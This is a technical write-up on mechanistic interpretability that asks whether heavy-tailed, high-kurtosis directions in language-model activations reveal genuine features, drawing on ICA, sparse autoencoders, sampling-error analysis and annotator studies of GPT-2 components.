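A useful experiment would compare four treatments of the activations, using the same tokens and directions for each: raw, with the first token and any extremely long vectors removed, row-normalised, and whitened. If random directions had heavy tails only in the raw data, a few outliers would be responsible. If the tails remained after removing outliers but disappeared with row normalisation, the cause would be more general variation in length, such as a shared scale. The experiment should report the full range of kurtosis over random directions, since a single large-amplitude feature can leave one direction nearly Gaussian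 and give another an excess kurtosis of 200. It should also fit the ICA directions on one half of the tokens and compute their kurtosis on the other half, so that chance patterns don't inflate the result.

Finding that random directions look Gaussian would not show that the mixing of many features is the reason. Lyu and Simoncelli's experiment on photographs suggests a test. A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into contributions from separate features. We could shuffle each feature's values among the tokens, independently of the other features, and add the contributions up again. Every feature would keep its direction and its histogram, but the features would no longer depend on one another. For the shuffled data, the cumulant formula predicts the excess kurtosis along any direction. The difference between the shuffled and unshuffled reconstructions would measure the effect of dependence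 between features. Both reconstructions omit the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to capture, so we would need to examine that part separately.

The most decisive experiment would use a network whose features are known in advance. The autoencoder trained on 10,000 common words would be a good choice. Using artificial data, researchers could also control the number of features and how often they are active, while letting the network learn the directions. In 1,000 dimensions, with independent features and roughly random directions, the argument makes these predictions:

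| Features (n) | Active number (k) | Excess kurtosis, random direction | Excess kurtosis, feature direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| 200,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.9 | 14 |

The number and size of the active features must vary between inputs, as they do in the running example. Otherwise random directions would look Gaussian even at k = 1, and the experiment could not detect the effect of k.

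## Does a heavy tail show that a direction is a feature?

The calculations so far predict the shape of a sparse feature's histogram. Someone looking for unknown features has to reason in the opposite direction, from a heavy-tailed histogram to a feature. The mathematics fully justifies this inference in one idealised case.

### No more features than dimensions

Suppose there are n independent features, no more than the number of dimensions, and we whiten the activations within the space that the features span. Let the columns of a matrix A be the whitened feature directions, scaled so that every feature value has variance 1. Whitening then means that AAᵀ is the identity matrix, and because A is square, its columns must be perpendicular. We can therefore use them as coordinate axes. For a unit vector q with coordinates qᵢ on these axes, the cumulant formula becomes

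excess kurtosis along q = Σ qᵢ⁴γᵢ,

where γᵢ is the excess kurtosis of feature i. If every γᵢ is positive, as it is for sparse features, the local maxima of this sum are exactly the feature directions and their opposites:

- Write wᵢ = qᵢ². The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and the excess kurtosis is Σγᵢwᵢ².
- Suppose q mixes two features, a and b. Moving a small weight t from b to a changes the excess kurtosis by 2t(γₐwₐ − γᵦwᵦ) + t²(γₐ + γᵦ), where the subscript β stands for b.
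- If the first term is negative, we can move the weight the other way. The second term is always positive, so one of the two moves raises the excess kurtosis, and a mixture can't be a local maximum.
- Suppose q points along feature a alone. Moving a small weight t to other features changes the excess kurtosis by −2tγₐ plus terms of order t², so it falls. Every feature is therefore a local maximum.

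If a search climbs to a local peak in kurtosis, the direction it finds is a feature. A high kurtosis away from a peak doesn't show that a direction is a feature. Halfway between two features that each have an excess kurtosis of 600, the excess kurtosis is still 300. A feature that is active half the time may have an excess kurtosis of only 3, but it is still at a local peak.

Some evidence also suggests that heavy tails appear as networks learn features. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) tracked the first-layer filters of three image-recognition networks during training. The filters' outputs were close to Gaussian at first. Their excess kurtosis rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, when the filters turned into edge detectors.

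### More features than dimensions

If n is larger than m, A has more columns than rows. AAᵀ can still be the identity, but the columns can't all be perpendicular. Turning q towards one feature therefore also changes its overlap with others, so the proof no longer works.

The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network is an extreme case. If five independent features have the same distribution and their directions form a regular pentagon in two dimensions, the sums Σcᵢ² and Σcᵢ⁴ are the same for every direction. The excess kurtosis is therefore always 0.3 times that of a single feature, whether the direction lies along a feature or between two. Skewness is zero in every direction, so neither measure can show where the five features lie.

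Ge and Ma proved that if the feature directions are instead random in a high-dimensional space, the peaks stay close to the features until n approaches m². But Liu and Han point out that standard ICA finds at most one component per dimension, so in the running example it can return at most 1,000 of the 20,000 features. It also requires the components to be perpendicular after whitening. The perpendicular set closest to 1,000 random feature directions is about 32 degrees from each of them, which roughly halves each feature's contribution to the excess kurtosis.

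### Heavy tails with other causes

In the earlier example of ten positive features that fire together, the heaviest tail lay along their shared direction, which was not the direction of any single feature. Something similar may happen with a layer-6 component of GPT-2 Small that Liu and Han traced through a sentence about a visit to a bank. It became active around "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas the sparse autoencoder features they plotted mostly peaked at a single token. The component could be one feature for financial contexts or the sum of several features that tend to occur together, and we can't tell which from its histogram.

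A few unusual tokens can also produce a heavy tail. A value 14 standard deviations from the mean adds 14⁴, or about 38,000, to the sum of fourth powers used to calculate kurtosis. Ricci and colleagues note that practitioners therefore usually prefer measures of non-Gaussianity that grow more slowly. Liu and Han's search used one based on log cosh x, to which the same value adds only about 13. Even so, a component that they tentatively labelled as responding to a memorised string in a code snippet had a kurtosis of 184, among the ten highest of the 150 components they sampled.

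#### Structure that was already in the text

Words are sparse before any network processes them, so a direction can have a heavy tail even in an untrained network. Suppose such a network assigns every token in its vocabulary a random direction in 1,000 dimensions. Along the direction of a word that makes up one token in 1,000, the excess kurtosis is about 250.

Heap and colleagues tested how far this matters for sparse autoencoders by training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled autoencoder feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token received fresh random numbers, which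 destroyed the structure of the text.

Random layers can preserve sparse structure. If h = Σsᵢdᵢ, multiplying by any matrix W gives Wh = ΣsᵢWdᵢ, which has the same feature values with new directions. The nonlinear parts of a layer complicate this, but in toy experiments a random nonlinear network preserved the structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it.

In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models than in large ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, need not be rare in the data.

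A word's direction in a random network fits the definition of a feature used here, since the network adds a sparse value times a fixed vector. So a heavy tail can correctly identify a feature that training didn't create. Heap and colleagues didn't measure the kurtosis of projections, but comparing it in trained and random copies of one model would show how much of the heavy tail comes from the text alone.

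### Heavy tails by chance

Even Gaussian noise has some excess kurtosis in a finite sample. If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of x⁴ over N independent inputs has variance 96/N. Computing the kurtosis also involves dividing by the squared sample variance, which cancels much of this error, because a sample with too many large values also has too large a variance. To first order, the remaining error equals the error in the average of x⁴ − 6x², which has variance 24/N. This gives the standard error used earlier, √(24/N), or about 0.005 for a million inputs.

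Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so the true error can be larger. If a direction mostly reflects a document's topic, the number of documents matters more than the number of tokens. For 10,000 documents, the error would be closer to 0.05.

Rare features are harder to measure. A feature that fires once in a million tokens on average has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of a million. If it appears r times, always at the same size and without interference, the sample's excess kurtosis is about 1,000,000/r, so one appearance gives about a million and two give about half a million. Interference makes rare features even harder to measure. In the running example, one activation of size 1 raises the excess kurtosis by only about 0.0001, far below the sampling error. Even if we already knew the feature's direction, it would need to fire about 65 times in a million inputs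 to raise the excess kurtosis by four standard errors.

#### Searching through noise

The formula √(24/N) applies to a direction chosen before seeing the data. Searching many directions and keeping the most extreme can turn up convincing patterns in noise.

A search over directions can find almost any pattern when there are too few inputs. *High dimensionality* (2019) proves that n points with at least n − 1 coordinates can be projected into any non-degenerate two-dimensional arrangement. One example uses 2,000 gene measurements from each of 62 tissue samples and finds a projection that matches an arbitrary picture in which tumour and normal tissue are separate. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) proves a related result for searches that minimize kurtosis. Once the noise has about as many dimensions as there are inputs, some direction of pure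 noise reaches an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

Language-model studies usually have many more inputs than dimensions. *Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) shows that every projection of Gaussian noise approaches a Gaussian as the number of inputs per dimension grows without limit, but that some projections remain non-Gaussian if this number stays fixed. *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit* (Zhou and Montanari, 2022) bounds how non-Gaussian those projections can be.

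A projection may exist without any practical algorithm being able to find it. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) worked out exactly which histograms a broad class of algorithms, including many gradient-based methods, can find in Gaussian noise, in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*. For symmetric histograms, each input's projection can be pictured as the end point of a random walk, which would be Gaussian if every step had the standard size. The algorithm can lengthen some steps and shorten others, but the mean squared change in step size can be at most m/N, for N inputs in m dimensions.

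To create heavy tails, the algorithm should lengthen the steps of walks that are already far from zero and shorten the rest. This changes the overall shape of the histogram and gives a maximum excess kurtosis of about 8.5√(m/N) when N is much larger than m. A search can also point at one input, which gives about m²/N, as calculated earlier. The table compares the two for Gaussian noise in 1,000 dimensions.

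| Inputs (N) | Standard error, direction chosen in advance | Search that reshapes the whole histogram | Direction pointing at one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.85 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.085 | 0.1 |

A feature direction in the running example has an excess kurtosis of 1.4. With a million inputs, that is only slightly more than a search could find in noise, and with 100,000 inputs, it is much less than a search could find. Half of the 150 ICA components that Liu and Han sampled from language models have an excess kurtosis above 20, which is more than a search could find in noise.

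Spikes caused by single inputs are a familiar problem in ICA. Särelä and Vigário (2003) warned in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* that ICA produces spike-like signals when there are too few samples or too much noise. Checking a direction on new inputs will expose such a spike, because its heavy tail disappears. But Grozavescu and Girolami point out that this check doesn't fix the search, which has still failed to find the real direction. They recommend searching fewer dimensions if there is an independent way to know where the signal lies.

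### Features without heavy tails

Common features don't always have heavy tails. If a feature is either present or absent and is present with probability p, its excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6. This is zero when p is about 21% or 79%, and negative in between. A direction that represents whether the text is in English could therefore have very light tails. One of Liu and Han's GPT-2 components, which they couldn't label, has an excess kurtosis of −1.1. That is too far from zero to be chance in a million tokens, and the component might be a feature of this kind.

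A feature with Gaussian values is even harder to find. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) observes that a projection sometimes looks Gaussian for reasons other than random mixing, and suggests treating a projection as interesting if it is closer to Gaussian than random mixing would make it. If we added a Gaussian feature to the running example, active on every input and with a variance of 0.1, about equal to the background variance, the excess kurtosis along its direction would drop from 0.09 to about 0.02. A million inputs would be enough to measure this drop, but a search for heavy tails would miss it.

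A sparse feature's direction can also look nearly Gaussian, because interference from other features multiplies the feature's excess kurtosis by the square of its share of the variance along that direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with random directions and about 20 features active at a time. The paper didn't measure kurtosis, but at this density the formulas predict only about twice as much excess kurtosis along a feature as along a random direction. Yet when all features were equally common, one type of sparse autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A method that explains each activation vector as a whole can therefore recover features that barely show up in a histogram.

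Finally, the search may fail for lack of data. Ricci and colleagues studied data that are Gaussian in every direction but one. In d dimensions, about d samples contain enough information to find the exception, but efficient algorithms need about d². FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, needs about d⁴ when it starts from a random direction. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, these are a thousand, a million and a trillion samples. On patches of real photographs, however, FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction with about d² samples, which the researchers attribute to how strongly non-Gaussian images are.

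### Do heavy-tailed directions mean anything to people?

Liu and Han had expert annotators examine the random sample of 150 components to find out whether they were interpretable. The annotators looked at the tokens where each component was strongest, proposed a label, and wrote sentences to test it. For example, a component labelled "after" responded strongly to "The puppy ran after the ball" and hardly at all when "through" replaced "after". The annotators found usable labels for 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new sentences and judged 121 supported and six partly supported.

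The table compares these labels with the components' excess kurtosis:

| Excess kurtosis | Components | High-confidence label | No usable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 10 | 1 (10%) | 6 |
| Above 1.2, up to 20 | 65 | 55 (85%) | 1 |
| Above 20 | 75 | 71 (95%) | 1 |

The big difference is between components with almost no excess kurtosis and all the others. Several of the ten components with the lowest excess kurtosis may be noise. Among the others, heavier tails bring only a modest further improvement.

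The audit had no comparison group of random directions, so we don't know how often annotators would have found a label for one. An earlier experiment by Cunningham and colleagues partly addresses this. They automatically scored several kinds of direction by how well a written description predicted activations. Sparse autoencoder features did best overall, and ICA was the best of the alternatives, which included principal components and random directions.

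They also found a weak link between kurtosis and interpretability among the autoencoder features. They report a correlation of 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in the table, so kurtosis accounts for at most about 6% of the variation in interpretability scores. An autoencoder's nonlinearity also makes tails heavier, so the result isn't a clean test of projections.

#### Real units or easy labels?

One explanation for why people can label heavy-tailed directions is that networks represent information in sparse units, and heavy tails reveal those units. Another is that heavy tails pick out whatever is easiest to label. For example, a direction that responds only to one rare word has a very heavy tail, and people can name it after a glance at its strongest examples.

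Liu and Han measured how much text each component depends on. Starting from the target token, they added preceding tokens one at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest, with the right sign. Components with higher kurtosis needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Of the 19 sampled components with an excess kurtosis above 100, 18 have labels that refer to a word, symbol, word fragment or short phrase, and the other is the component for the memorised string. Components labelled with broader subjects, such as immigration policy or computer security, mostly have much lower excess kurtosis.

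The feature model predicts this pattern. With Gaussian amplitudes, a feature for a rare word that is active on one token in 1,000 has an excess kurtosis of about 3,000, while a feature for a topic that is active on one token in ten has an excess kurtosis of only 27. Ranking directions by kurtosis would put the rare word first even if the network relied more on the topic. So both explanations are probably right. Very low kurtosis is a useful sign that a component may be noise, but among clearly non-Gaussian components, higher kurtosis mainly indicates that a feature is active less often.

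If heavy-tailed directions are real units, different methods should also find the same ones. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the closest direction in a public sparse autoencoder. In the sample of 150, the median match in each model had a cosine of 0.42 to 0.44. That is well above the 0.1 or 0.15 we would expect from matching a random direction against tens of thousands of candidates, but the angle is still about 65 degrees. The closest matches reached 0.68 to 0.75, and the worst were no better than chance.

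A component and an autoencoder feature can point in different directions and still respond to similar content. The "after" component had a cosine of only 0.44 with its closest autoencoder feature, but that feature was the most active one on the component's top example. A component for "water" had no close match, although the second expert supported its label.

The autoencoders are an imperfect standard too. Korznikov and colleagues trained some versions in which either the reading directions or the writing directions stayed random, and others in which the writing directions could move only a limited distance from a random start. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. The limit on movement is fairly loose, because a direction can keep the required cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature.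 But the result shows that a good label is weak evidence that a method has found the network's own directions.

A good label also doesn't show that the network uses a feature, as Shi and colleagues point out. Testing that requires changing the feature and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Liu and Han partly did this by removing the components most associated with a given subject. When they removed only a few, the effect on a classifier for that subject was more selective than when they removed the same number of autoencoder features. But the classifiers were separate from the language model and trained on its activations, so the experiment shows that the components carry information about the subject, not that the language model relies on them.
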